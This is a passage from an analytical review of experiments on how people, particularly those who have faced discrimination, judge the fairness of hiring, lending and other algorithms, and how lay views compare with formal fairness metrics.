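Each participant in the skin-cancer and interview experiments rated only one decision-maker. The results therefore show that some people think less of human evaluators, but they do not show that anyone compared the algorithm with a human while rating it. A survey experiment in eight European countries tested this comparison directly. More than 11,000 people estimated how likely they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI systems made the decision, and how likely if human recruiters did. The researchers randomised the order of the two questions.

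According to *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, a 2026 University of Exeter press release, people who considered AI first were more worried about discrimination by recruiters than people who considered recruiters first. Those who considered recruiters first were less worried about AI. Since only the order varied, the comparison must have shifted the answers. The press release does not give the size of the effects, which could be small and still statistically significant in so large a survey.

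The samples approximated national populations, so most respondents were probably not from minoritised ethnic groups. Comparing AI with humans is therefore not limited to people who have suffered discrimination. Those who have may make the comparison more readily, or have a lower opinion of recruiters to begin with, but the university does not report results by group.

### Reading about past injustice

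In the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues, thinking about biased recruiters seemed to make one group of participants judge a hiring algorithm more favourably and another group judge it less favourably.

All 716 participants, who lived in the United States, read about a company that uses an algorithm to score job applicants and decide whom to interview. In the scenario, an investigation then found that Black applicants got lower scores than similarly qualified white applicants. Half, chosen at random, first read two paragraphs about hiring in America, which described how companies had refused to hire Black applicants while favouring white ones and said that Black people still face difficulties today.

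The researchers designed the sample to be about half white (372 people) and pooled the other 344 into a single "disadvantaged" group. This group included 127 Black, 123 Asian and 39 mixed-race people, along with 55 who chose another category or did not give their race. Everyone rated the algorithm from −3 to 3. The averages below come from the published regression coefficients.

| | Pooled minority group, no paragraphs | Pooled minority group, paragraphs | White, no paragraphs | White, paragraphs |
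|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | −1.56 | −1.17 | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| Procedural fairness | −1.46 | −1.08 | −1.11 | −1.47 |
| Interpersonal fairness | −1.35 | −1.04 | −1.34 | −1.57 |
| Trust | −1.48 | −1.29 | −1.27 | −1.55 |

Over the whole sample, the paragraphs made no difference because the two groups' ratings moved in opposite directions. The average distributive fairness rating rose by 0.39 among minority participants and fell by 0.27 among white participants. The 0.66-point difference between these changes (the interaction) was significant, as were the interactions for the other three ratings. After reading the paragraphs, minority participants also agreed less that the company should stop using the algorithm, while white participants agreed more.

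The evidence that the groups responded differently is fairly good, but the evidence for each group's own change is weaker. The minority group's rise in trust was not significant, and a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that the white group's fall was significant only for procedural fairness. No group came close to rating the algorithm as fair. Ratings so near the bottom of the scale had little room to fall, which may have hidden larger effects.

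Pooling the minority participants makes their result hard to interpret. The paragraphs and the algorithm's bias both concerned Black applicants, but only 37 per cent of the group was Black. An Asian participant who became more positive was not excusing discrimination against Asian people. When Lima and colleagues divided the group more finely, the difference from white participants remained, and their graphs show both Black and Asian participants becoming more positive. But the experiment had only 127 Black participants across the two conditions, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much their views changed.

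Lima and colleagues suggest that one explanation is that the paragraphs stressed people's long history of discrimination, which may have made the algorithm seem less bad by comparison. As evidence, they cite earlier findings that reminding people that doctors can be biased raised support for medical algorithms, and that women were more in favour of hiring algorithms when the alternative was evaluation by men.

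Comparison cannot be the whole explanation, because white participants read the same paragraphs and became more critical. Lima and colleagues suggest that white participants may have needed the reminder that Black applicants are vulnerable, which made the algorithm's victims more vivid to them. Minority participants were more likely to have experienced discrimination, so they may not have needed the reminder and noticed the human culprits instead. The European respondents were also answering a different question, about their own risk of discrimination. White Americans judging how a company treats Black applicants have less reason to consider which evaluator would be safer for themselves.

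This account is plausible, but the researchers devised it after seeing an unexpected result. No participant read about a human recruiter who discriminated in the same way, so the experiment has no H to compare with A. The groups might also picture algorithms differently, with minority participants imagining a rational assistant and white participants a tool of exploitation. White participants may have wanted to give the answer that an anti-racist text seemed to invite. The paragraphs are less likely to have taught them something new, because their belief in racial injustice did not rise.

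White participants who read the paragraphs also happened to be about 0.3 points more liberal, on a five-point scale, than those who did not. That could have made them look more critical, but the two groups still responded differently after controlling for political views.

The experiment also varied what participants were told about the algorithm. A third read that it learns from the company's past decisions, and another third read this and a warning that it will repeat any bias in those decisions. Lima and colleagues expected the explanations to make people more critical, since someone who knows where the scores come from has less reason to trust them over the recruiters. The explanations raised agreement that algorithms reproduce human bias from 1.25 to 1.84 and 2.01 respectively, on a scale from −3 to 3, but had no overall effect on ratings of fairness or trust. On two of the four ratings,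 distributive fairness and trust, the warning about bias made white participants more negative relative to minority participants.

### Avoiding people after discrimination

A person may also choose a machine just to avoid dealing with another human. In *Unveiling coping mechanisms in marketplace discrimination*, Talebi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) found that consumers relied more on AI recommendations, relative to human ones, after suffering discrimination in the marketplace. The findings come from three laboratory studies and one field study of real customers' choices.

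The proposed explanation is embarrassment. Someone who has been humiliated by a shop assistant may not want to ask another one for advice, and turning to the AI is a way of coping. Consistent with this, the preference for AI held for products used in public but weakened for products used in private.

If that is right, the preference is weak evidence that customers think the AI is fair. A customer can take an AI's advice without believing that it treats everyone equally. The stakes are also low because the customer can ignore a recommendation, whereas a loan applicant cannot ignore a lender's decision. Still, the finding suggests another reason H might fall in a survey, since ratings of interpersonal fairness concern exactly the kind of encounter the customer wants to avoid.

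### Does the openness rest on a mistake?

An algorithm that learns from biased decisions can be biased too. If people who have suffered discrimination are more open to algorithms only because they think a machine cannot be prejudiced, their openness is a mistake that a company could exploit. In the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, Professor Florian Stoeckel, who led the European survey, warns that those who want the public to accept AI could dwell on the failings of human recruiters instead of showing that their own system is fair.

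Six of Lee and Rich's 21 interviewees mistakenly thought that AI could not be unfair. One reasoned that it was hard to see how AI could be unfair "if the AI is purely scientific." Three of the six were white and three were Black. Two of the Black interviewees hoped for this reason that AI would avoid doctors' bias against Black people.

But interviewees who mistrusted doctors did not generally trust machines. Six other interviewees, all Black and with medium or high mistrust, raised the possibility of biased AI before the researchers mentioned it. Most were thinking of racial bias, and one pointed out that sensors were originally poor at detecting dark skin. None of the white interviewees brought up bias unprompted, and one white man with low mistrust said afterwards that he had assumed fairness was "baked in".

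Participants in the hiring experiment held a more moderate view. They had just read about an algorithm that discriminated, and on average they agreed that algorithms reproduce human bias. Yet they leaned towards thinking that humans are more biased than algorithms when screening applicants, averaging about 5.3 on a scale where 4 means equally biased and 7 means humans are definitely more biased. White and minority participants gave similar answers. People can therefore prefer an algorithm they know is biased if they think recruiters are more biased.

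Whether they are right depends on the algorithm and the recruiters. Suppose recruiters invite 30 per cent of white applicants to interview and 18 per cent of equally qualified Black applicants. An algorithm that invites 28 and 22 per cent respectively still discriminates, but a Black applicant has good reason to prefer it. She would gain nothing from an algorithm that copied the recruiters exactly.

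She could even lose. If she applies to ten companies whose recruiters decide independently, her chance of at least one interview is

1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

If all ten companies buy the same algorithm and it gives each the same answer, her chance is 0.18. A person who compares one algorithm with one recruiter would miss this, even if they judged each one accurately.

Algorithms also lose much of their perceived advantage over prejudiced recruiters when they appear to stereotype people. In *Like Human, Like Algorithm*, Sarial-Abi and Giannetti (2026) used one secondary-data study and four experiments to examine how members of groups protected by discrimination law respond to algorithms that discriminate. They responded more negatively when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. The paper reports this for several causes of bias, including unrepresentative training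 data and rules that rely on proxies.

Assurances from employers seem to have little influence. In their British study, Koch-Bayram and colleagues told half the participants that the company had chosen its evaluator to prevent bias and prejudice. The statement made no detectable difference to fairness ratings, even among people who had suffered discrimination. The University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes a survey of nearly 250 people, which suggests that applicants do not believe such claims and may resent them.

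Lee and Rich's interviewees reacted similarly to four descriptions of the skin-cancer AI. Fifteen of the 21 preferred the version that promised to eliminate racial and other discrimination, but the most mistrustful doubted this promise, and one called it "lip service". A vaguer promise of fairness made one woman more worried, because she had not thought of unfairness until then. Everyone was somewhat reassured that the AI had learned from 129,450 images and performed as well as 21 dermatologists. Ten of the 17 people with medium or high mistrust had questions about this comparison, such as who the dermatologists were and how often they were right. Three of the six who had worried about bias also wanted to know how many of the images showed different skin colours.

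## When the decision goes against the person or their group

Nobody in the hiring experiment by Lima and colleagues had applied for the job, so the algorithm they judged could not harm them. Suppose instead that a lender's model refuses more women than men, and a woman it refused calls it unfair. Her reason may be self-interest (she wanted the loan), identity (the model puts women at a disadvantage) or lived experience (the refusal resembles how banks have treated her before). Each would lower her fairness rating, so researchers cannot tell from the rating alone which one she had in mind.

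### Passing and failing

Outcome favourability is the tendency to call a decision fair when it benefits oneself. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, measured it among US workers on Mechanical Turk in early 2019. They told the workers that the site was trying out an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to tasks that often pay more. The workers read a description of the algorithm and a table of its error rates for different groups. They said whether they expected to pass, submitted their worker ID and then received a result. The researchers chose the results at random and explained this afterwards. Of the 579 workers in the analysis, 292 passed and 287 failed.

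The error rates also varied at random. In one version, they were between 6.2 and 6.5 per cent for every group. In the other, the algorithm made errors for 10.7 per cent of women and 2.6 per cent of men, and for 0.7 per cent of white workers and between 5.8 and 14.1 per cent of other racial groups. (The published table has no row for Black workers.) Workers rated the algorithm's fairness on six items, each from 1 to 7, and the regression gives

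rating = 4.28 − 1.03 × failed − 0.40 × uneven errors + 0.66 × expected to pass

A worker who expected to pass, and did, would rate the algorithm with uneven errors at about 4.5. If the same worker failed, they would rate the algorithm with even errors at 3.9. Passing or failing therefore affected ratings more than the disparity in errors did, at least at these error rates.

The study may understate the effect of the disparity. Workers saw the table before they said whether they expected to pass, and one woman over 54 wrote that her sex and age "puts me at at least 2 disadvantages with this system". The uneven errors had already lowered the expectations of workers like her, and the regression counts that part of the effect as an effect of expectation. The table also did not show whether an error meant wrongly failing a good worker or wrongly passing a bad one.

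People who rate an algorithm lower when it decides against them are not necessarily being selfish. A worker who knows her record is good learns from failing that the algorithm makes mistakes, which is a reason to rate it lower. This cannot be the whole explanation, because workers who expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did. But people judge decisions by their results even when they have no stake in them. In *Artificial fairness?*, an experiment about police decisions, participants considered a decision less biased if it turned out well, whether an algorithm or a human had made it.

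Failing lowered women's ratings by 0.56 points more than men's, and the ratings of workers without a bachelor's degree by 1.14 points more than those of workers with a higher degree. Wang and colleagues suggest that education helps people think beyond their own interest, but workers with less education may also have needed the better-paid tasks more. Only 70 workers had a higher degree, and the researchers tested 22 such interactions, of which about one would be significant by chance alone. Three were significant. Two of these concerned failing, and the one for education was the stronger.

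If women were defending women as a group, they should also have reacted more strongly than men to errors being four times as common for women. Their reaction was not detectably stronger. It was an estimated 0.10 points weaker than men's, though the margin of error was about half a point either way.

The results are too imprecise to show whether failing affected Black workers differently from other workers. The estimated effect was 0.92 points weaker for Black workers, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 points stronger to 2.1 points weaker.

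Outcome favourability can nevertheless produce a racial gap when researchers survey people about real decisions. If a lender refuses 60 per cent of Black applicants and 40 per cent of white applicants, and each refusal lowers a rating by 1.03 points, the average ratings will differ by

(0.60 − 0.40) × 1.03 ≈ 0.21 points

even if Black and white applicants reason in exactly the same way. Controlling for the result would remove this gap from the analysis. It would not show that the refusals were fair.

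### Losing out to a friend

Kim, Lee and Oh (2024), in *Questioning Artificial Intelligence*, varied whether the participant or a friend of a different race got the worse result from an automated system. In August 2022 they recruited 604 US participants through Prolific, of whom 442 were white and 162 were people of colour. Participants thought of a friend of a different race but the same gender, age, education and economic status. They then read nine scenarios in which both used the same system and one did worse. In the first, a bank's website offered one of them loans at higher interest rates. Half the participants, chosen at random, read scenarios in which they always did worse ("self" in the table), while the other half read scenarios in which the friend always did.

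The averages below come from the published regression coefficients. All scales run from 1 to 7.

| | People of colour, self | People of colour, friend | White, self | White, friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 2.83 | 3.31 | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| Trust | 2.49 | 2.89 | 2.84 | 2.57 |
| Questioning the outcome | 5.35 | 4.88 | 4.69 | 5.37 |
| Negative emotion | 4.98 | 4.19 | 4.53 | 4.76 |
| Likely in everyday life | 4.07 | 3.96 | 3.50 | 4.32 |

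People of colour rated the outcome as less fair, and trusted the system less, when they lost than when the friend did. White participants trusted the system more when they lost, by 0.28 points, but their fairness ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which was not significant (p = 0.645). Kim and colleagues state that white participants showed the opposite pattern to people of colour, but this is true only of trust.

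The researchers attribute the results to different groups' lived experience of discrimination, but they did not ask participants whether they had experienced any. Another possible explanation is that participants, whatever their own race, may have judged the system more harshly when it harmed a person of colour. Every white participant had chosen a friend of colour, so the system harmed a person of colour both when a white participant's friend lost and when a participant of colour lost. Trust was almost the same in these two conditions (2.57 and 2.49), and so was the tendency to question the outcome (5.37 and 5.35).

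A rough calculation separates this from the effect of losing personally. Averaging the self-minus-friend difference across the two groups gives the effect of being the loser:

fairness: (−0.48 + 0.05) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.22

trust: (−0.40 + 0.28) ÷ 2 = −0.06

Half the gap between the two differences gives the effect of the loser being a person of colour:

fairness: (−0.48 − 0.05) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.27

trust: (−0.40 − 0.28) ÷ 2 = −0.34

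On this reading, both mattered for fairness, but trust depended almost entirely on the loser's race. The wording of the fairness question may explain part of the contrast, because rating how fair the outcome was "for you" invites people to think about their own interests.

The calculation assumes that all participants of colour chose white friends, but 42 per cent (68 people) did not. If only the loser's race mattered, these participants' ratings should not have depended on whether they or their friend lost. But their ratings moved in the same direction as those of participants with white friends, though apparently by less. This suggests that losing personally mattered too, although the comparison is imprecise because the group is small.

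Lived experience could still be part of the explanation. A person who has faced discrimination may recognise it in a higher interest rate, especially since the scenarios never said that race was the reason. But white participants also seem to have recognised it. They thought such an outcome much more likely to happen to their friend than to themselves (4.32 against 3.50), and they could have learned this from the news or from the friend. People of colour did not rate the two likelihoods significantly differently.

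### Discrimination against other members of one's group

Another way to separate identity from personal loss is to ask people about discrimination against others in their group. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti did this in four experiments on Prolific, all with participants who were women or African Americans. Three of the experiments also varied whether participants read about a particular cause of the discrimination.

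| Participants | Scenario | Cause | Rating with this cause | Rating without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 366 African Americans | Face recognition that lets new doctors into a hospital | Unrepresentative training data | 3.24 | 4.04 |
| 380 African Americans | Car insurance premiums | A rule using proxies | 1.81 | 2.34 |
| 422 women | Online courses that a university offers to students | A rule using statistics about women | 4.66 | 4.11 |

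The ratings run from 1 to 7. The first is willingness to recommend the hospital, and the other two are attitudes to the insurer and the university. All three differences are significant. The cause made no significant difference for other participants, who read that the algorithm had favoured their group.

According to Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, the statistical rule softened the response because statistics seem objective, whereas the other two causes make the algorithm seem to stereotype people as humans do. They tested this explanation most directly with 191 women who read about a recruiting algorithm. The women's attitude to the company averaged 2.53 when the algorithm discriminated against women and 3.55 when it favoured them. Those who read about discrimination also agreed more strongly that the algorithm relied on stereotypes, such as that women are emotional. This belief accounted for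 about a fifth of the difference in attitude (0.20 of 1.02 points). Even that share is uncertain, because women who disliked the company for other reasons may have been more willing to believe that its algorithm relied on stereotypes.

The researchers also analysed 2,244 complaints containing a word such as "algorithm" or "computer", which older Americans had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator. Complaints with words about discrimination were more negative in tone and more often contained words linked to stereotypes of old age. These data add little to the experiments because the word lists are crude. Any word containing "fair" counted as a sign of discrimination, even if it appeared only in the name of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the stereotype words included "grandchild" and "vacation".

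The comparison between causes also has a weakness, because each experiment used a different scenario and only women read about the statistical rule. African Americans might be less forgiving of an insurer that used statistics about Black drivers.

Because the participants had lost nothing themselves, their reactions to the discrimination cannot be an effect of outcome favourability in the strict sense. But they could imagine being the next customer, and the researchers measured neither past discrimination nor the reactions of people outside the group. The researchers also asked participants about the company rather than the fairness of the decision, and someone can think a decision unfair and still recommend the hospital.

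Petzel and Sowerby (2025) compared groups in three preregistered experiments, reported in *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions*. Participants viewed exchanges with ChatGPT with or without racial or gender disparities in salary. Black Americans and women found language models more trustworthy after the unbiased exchanges, and this trust accounted for a greater intention to use them. Among white Americans and men, the intention to use the models depended on whether the prejudiced answers matched their implicit biases, the automatic associations that people may not be aware of.

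The salary disparities were in someone else's conversation, so identity again seems to matter even when people lose nothing directly. The result for white Americans and men also shows that members of the same group can react differently to the same prejudice, depending on what they already believe. Researchers who compare only group averages would miss this.

### An interviewer of the same race or sex

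The apparent identity of the decision-maker can also affect judgements. Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep Bias*, arranged practice job interviews with a photorealistic on-screen avatar that was controlled by a language model and looked like a Black or white man or woman. The analysis covered 215 participants, 102 Black and 113 white, who lived in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. The avatar asked each participant four questions about a customer support job and could respond to their answers. It then rejected everyone with the same message, so differences between the conditions could not come from different outcomes.

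Participants rated the fairness of the outcome from 1 to 5.

| | Same sex | Different sex |
|---|---|---|
| Same race | 2.92 | 2.62 |
| Different race | 2.64 | 2.90 |

Participants who shared only their race or only their sex with the avatar found the rejection least fair. Those who shared both rated its fairness about the same as those who shared neither. Nordqvist's press article *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews* (2026) opens by reporting that the people most similar to their avatars felt more unfairly treated. The averages do not support this, and the article's later list of findings contradicts it. The article also claims that trust fell after the rejection, but Lau and colleagues measured trust only before it.

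The pattern for fairness needs replication. The gap of about 0.28 points between partial matches and the other conditions only just reached significance (p = 0.030), and nobody had predicted it from the usual theory that people favour their own group. The researchers suggest that mixed cues lead people to scrutinise more closely. The study also used only one avatar for each combination of race and sex, so participants may have been reacting to a particular face.

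A difference in race had a more predictable effect. Participants agreed more that their ethnicity had influenced their treatment when the avatar's race differed from theirs (an average of 2.19 on a five-point scale) than when it matched (1.82), though most people in both conditions apparently doubted that it had. The higher average combines Black applicants who met a white avatar with white applicants who met a Black one. These situations are not equivalent, since a Black applicant may have faced discrimination by white employers, and the sample had enough Black participants to make a separate comparison worthwhile.

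### Telling self-interest, identity and experience apart

An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying the result and the target of the bias independently. Black and white participants would apply for something they want, such as a paid task. The researchers would choose at random who gets it. They would also choose at random whether participants read that the model disadvantages Black applicants, white applicants or neither. A week earlier, participants would have answered questions about past discrimination, much as Lee and Rich measured medical mistrust before their experiment. The analysis would estimate

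rating = b₀ + b₁ × lost + b₂ × own group disadvantaged + b₃ × past discrimination × own group disadvantaged + …

Here b₁ measures outcome favourability. With past discrimination centred on its average, b₂ measures the reaction to bias against one's own group at a typical level of experience, and b₃ measures how much that reaction grows with experience. (The full regression would also include race and past discrimination on their own.)

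The most informative participants would be those for whom the explanations make opposite predictions. A Black applicant who gets the task from a model that disadvantages Black applicants has a selfish reason to call it fair and a group-based reason to call it unfair. Comparing Black participants who have suffered much discrimination with those who have suffered little would show whether experience affects their judgments beyond the effect of identity. White participants who have faced discrimination over age or disability would help show whether the discrimination has to be racial to have this effect. Researchers cannot randomly assign past discrimination, so b₃ would remain a correlation.

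Wang and colleagues came closest on the first two counts, since they varied the result and the error rates independently. But the unequal error rates they showed always favoured men and white workers, and they did not ask about past discrimination. Koch-Bayram and colleagues asked job applicants about past discrimination, but compared an algorithm with a human evaluator instead of varying who lost. Kim and colleagues varied who lost, but let participants choose the friend's race. Assigning each participant a friend of the same or a different race would largely fix this.

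*For Me or Against Me?* is closer to real refusals in one respect, because it examined how people reacted to decisions that went against them. Participants reacted less negatively to decisions from AI than to decisions from a human, because they thought AI was fairer. But the decisions might or might not have involved discrimination, so the study cannot separate reactions to a personal loss from reactions to bias against a group.

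The full experiment would need about 1,100 participants, half of them from the minoritised group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point difference between the two groups in how they react to losing. This assumes that ratings vary as much as in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the standard deviation was 1.5 points. Detecting differences by past discrimination within the minoritised group would take more participants.

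## How lay judgements compare with mathematical fairness definitions

The Mechanical Turk workers who applied for a qualification saw a table of error rates for each group. They might have judged the same algorithm differently if the table had shown pass rates instead. Several researchers have compared people's judgements with the formal definitions of fairness to see which definition comes closest to what people mean by fair.

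### Conflicting early results

Three studies from 2019 and 2020 reached different conclusions about how lay judgements compare with mathematical definitions of fairness. *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning* (Harrison, Hanson and colleagues, 2020) summarises the first two and reports the third. Srivastava and colleagues (2019) showed people a series of paired models for predicting risk or diagnosing illness. A program chose each new pair based on the person's earlier answers, and after twenty choices it identified the definition that best matched their view. Demographic parity, which requires the same rate of favourable predictions in each group, matched more people's views than any other definition in both settings.

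Saxena and colleagues (2019) asked participants to rate three ways for a loan officer to divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants tended to prefer dividing the money in proportion to the repayment rates. For example, applicants with rates of 90 and 60 per cent would get $30,000 and $20,000. The researchers called this calibrated fairness, which is different from calibration of a score. Participants also thought it fairer to give the whole sum to the better repayer than to split it equally, but only when the better repayer was Black. Harrison and colleagues' summary does not separate the answers of minoritised participants in either study.

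In their own experiment, 502 US workers on Mechanical Turk read that a city was considering a model to decide on bail for people charged with non-violent crimes. Each participant compared two imperfect models. One made a certain property equal for Black and white defendants but left another unequal, and the second model did the reverse. The properties were accuracy, the chance of getting bail, the share of defendants mistakenly denied bail (false positives), and whether the model used race. The researchers took half the rates from ProPublica's COMPAS data and invented the rest. One of the six pairs looked like this:

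| | Model with equal accuracy | Model with equal false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61% in both groups | 79% in one group, 53% in the other |
| Mistakenly denied bail | 45% in one group, 24% in the other | 35% in both groups |

When white defendants were the disadvantaged group, 54 per cent of participants preferred the model with equal false positives and 15 per cent preferred the one with equal accuracy. When Black defendants were disadvantaged, the figures were 57 and 18 per cent. Participants also preferred equal false positives to equal chances of bail, by 47 to 16 per cent, but only when white defendants were disadvantaged. This preference contradicts the result of Srivastava and colleagues. In the nine conditions without a clear winner, at least 24 per cent of participants supported each model.

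About 50 of the 502 participants were Black, or roughly four in each of the twelve conditions. Harrison and colleagues say they had too few non-white participants to test whether people object more when a model disadvantages their own group. Across all the models, Black participants' fairness ratings did not differ significantly from white participants'.

Lima and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred equalised odds for predicting child maltreatment.

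### How the question shapes the answer

Harrison and colleagues suspect that part of the conflict comes from how each study displayed the figures. The wording probably contributed too. Harrison and colleagues' study described a false positive as a defendant who is "mistakenly denied bail", which implies that someone was wronged, but described outcomes only as the likelihood of getting bail. In the loan example from the first section, the model approves 80 per cent of good repayers in both groups, yet it approves 56 applicants in one group and 44 in the other. Whether a person calls the model fair may well depend on which of these comparisons they see.

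The models in each pair also differed in accuracy. If the two groups are the same size, the model with equal false positives in the table is right 66 per cent of the time on average, and the other model 61 per cent. Some participants may simply have chosen the model that made fewer mistakes.

Saxena and colleagues also told participants how likely each applicant was to repay, which provides a reason for unequal treatment. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, tested how much such background information matters. Their 85 participants read about a hospital that uses AI to detect cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each question could state how accurate a model was when trained on one race alone, and how much training data the hospital had for each race. Participants then rated the fairness of three final models from 1 to 7. If the separate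 models were right 88 per cent of the time for Race A and 78 per cent for Race B, the options were:

| Final model | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal, at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keeps the gap | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants rated final models with equal accuracy as fairer than one with unequal accuracy. With no information about the separate models, they rated equal accuracy at the higher level as fairest. But when the separate models differed by ten percentage points, the final model that kept the gap got the highest average rating. It scored significantly higher than equal accuracy at the average level, but its lead over equal accuracy at the higher level was less certain.

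Tong and colleagues conclude that people accept a disparity if they think it reflects a real difference between the groups, such as cancer being harder to detect in one of them. The answers about training data partly fit this conclusion. When the race with the more accurate model also had more data, participants had no clear favourite among the three options, perhaps because collecting more data on the other race might close the gap. When the race with more data had the less accurate model, they mostly preferred to keep the gap. The researchers did not report testing whether these two patterns differ.

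One part of the result is hard to explain as a considered view of fairness, because equality at the higher level is better for Race B than keeping the gap and no worse for Race A. Participants may have doubted that anyone could build such a model, or, as Tong and colleagues suggest, they may have judged each option by its distance from the starting figures. A patient of Race B would have good reason to answer differently, but the races were invented, so no participant belonged to either.

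The sample was also unusual. The researchers recruited through computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and data science groups between November 2023 and January 2024. Of the 194 people who finished the survey, they excluded 109 for rushing, answering inconsistently or giving nearly the same rating throughout. The remaining 85 included 54 white, 15 Asian, 12 Black and 4 Hispanic people, and the researchers did not compare these groups.

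People depart even further from parity when they can see a measure of merit. Alkhathlan, Cachel and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, showed 480 US participants the grades of eight students and a proposed ranking for scholarships, from $8,000 for the first student down to $1,000 for the last. The participants read that a committee had made the ranking, so they were not judging an algorithm as such. The researchers scored each ranking on two formal measures, which both adapt demographic parity to ranked lists:

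- Attribute rank parity (ARP) takes every possible pair of students from different groups and counts how often each group's student ranks higher. The ideal is half the time.
- Normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL) checks whether the top one, top two, top three and so on contain a proportional share of each group, and gives more weight to the top places.

In one scenario, four students from one group all had higher grades than four from the other. A ranking by grade gave the first group $26,000 and the second $10,000. This ranking was completely unfair by both measures, NDKL and ARP, yet participants rated it among the fairest. In general, they liked a ranking less the further it strayed from the order of grades. They seemed to prefer rankings that did well on NDKL to those that did well on ARP, but the rankings that did well on NDKL also tended to stay closer to the grades,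 so this preference is weak evidence about the measures.

### What people choose for themselves

In all these studies the researchers decided which groups to compare and which definitions to offer. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) let potential loan applicants make both decisions. The researchers recruited 30 people without AI expertise, 17 of them women, for individual sessions of nearly two hours in Glasgow. Participants explored a simple model that rated people's credit as good or bad from 20 features (predictors), using a well-known German dataset. They chose and ranked the features on which the model should not discriminate, picked a fairness metric for each, and set the most unfairness they would accept. They could choose from eight metrics or make up their own.

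The published results cover 26 people. Specialists who work with this dataset usually check for bias by age, gender and foreign worker status. The participants chose the features on which they wanted to know whether the model's decisions put people at a disadvantage, which is a separate question from whether the features are fair to use. They chose six features each on average, and between them they chose 19 of the 20 features. Gender and foreign worker status were each chosen by 21 people and age by 20, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone, 12 chose the number of dependants and 10 chose the purpose of the loan.

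Nobody chose demographic parity, which specialists use more than almost any other metric. The most popular choice, with 31 of the 128 pairings of a feature with a metric, was counterfactual fairness. As the researchers presented it, this requires that an applicant's result stay the same if one feature changes and everything else about the applicant does not:

f(x, gender = woman) = f(x, gender = man)

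where x stands for all the other features. This is a weaker demand than it may appear. A model that never receives the applicant's gender passes automatically, even if it relies heavily on proxies for gender. (Causal versions of the definition avoid this by also adjusting whatever gender has influenced, such as income.) In practice, then, the participants' favourite metric is close to fairness through unawareness and has the same weakness.

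Participants invented or combined metrics in another 28 pairings. For example, two people wanted the model to ignore each person's gender and to approve creditworthy women and men at the same rate. Twenty of the 26 participants used different metrics for different features, whereas specialists often apply one metric to everything.

The limits they set look strict beside existing benchmarks, but the percentages do not all measure the same thing. The average limit was 6 per cent for counterfactual fairness by age and 3.2 per cent for equalised odds by foreign worker status. Luo and colleagues compare these with a US legal benchmark that allows a 20 per cent deviation and a common industry standard of about 10 per cent. The legal benchmark is a ratio, so a lender that approves 50 per cent of men must approve at least 40 per cent of women, a gap of 10 percentage points. A 6 per cent limit on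 counterfactual fairness means that changing only the applicant's age can alter the result for at most 6 applicants in 100. The researchers acknowledge that limits for different metrics are hard to compare.

The participants were probably still stricter than the specialists, but the researchers asked for "the maximum level of unfairness you are willing to accept" and never asked what accuracy or profit a lender should give up to stay within it. Very tight limits can also be impossible to test in small groups. The participants explored a set of 200 applicants, and in a group of 20, a single decision changes the approval rate by five percentage points.

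The researchers excluded the other four people they recruited from the results because those four did not think about fairness in terms of outcomes. They wanted the model to use information about the applicant's ability to repay, and two of them stressed that everyone should go through the same process. The researchers also excluded some answers from three of the remaining 26, who wanted to remove certain features from the model. Because the researchers analysed only judgements about outcomes, the results cannot show how many people would rather define fairness by the process.

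A second study from the same group suggests that many would. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people used the same dataset to build their own fairness criteria. They first described fairness in their own words, then saw cards explaining the eight existing metrics, and finally turned their ideas into 47 criteria that a computer could check.

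| Kind of criterion | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|
| One existing metric | 15 | 8 |
| Several existing metrics combined | 8 | 6 |
| A new metric for outcomes | 6 | 5 |
| A rule about how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

Rules about the process were the most common kind, even though all eight metrics on the cards concerned outcomes. Most of them excluded features such as gender or the telephone. One 19-year-old participant wrote a more elaborate rule. If w is the weight that the model gives a feature, his criterion was:

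- w for credit history and w for savings are not 0
- w for gender and w for age are 0
- w for credit history is larger than every other weight

One man proposed a new outcome metric for people with bad credit who asked for short loans. Among them, he wanted foreign workers and others to have the same chance of a good rating. Three people independently arrived at the false negative rate, which here is the share of people with good credit whom the model rates as bad. They applied it to all applicants together, without comparing groups.

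In this study, the most frequent combination of definitions was demographic parity with counterfactual fairness, though only two people used it. One of them wanted an applicant's result to stay the same if their gender were different, and wanted women and men to receive good ratings at equal rates. So the absence of demographic parity from the first study does not show that people reject it. They may find it insufficient on its own, but both samples are too small to show how common either view is.

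Both studies recruited for a mix of nationalities, but neither compared groups of participants. In the second, ten of the 18 people were women and ten gave a non-European nationality, such as Chinese, Indian or Iranian. Many of those with non-European nationalities may belong to a minoritised group in Scotland, but nationality is an imperfect guide to that. Five of the 18 reasoned from their own disadvantage. A Chinese woman who worked in education explained her concern about bias by saying, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason". Thirteen put themselves in someone else's place, often by recalling well-known discrimination against women or older people. Lived experience thus affected which groups some people wanted to protect, but people without the relevant experience often named the same groups.

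### Equal treatment and redress

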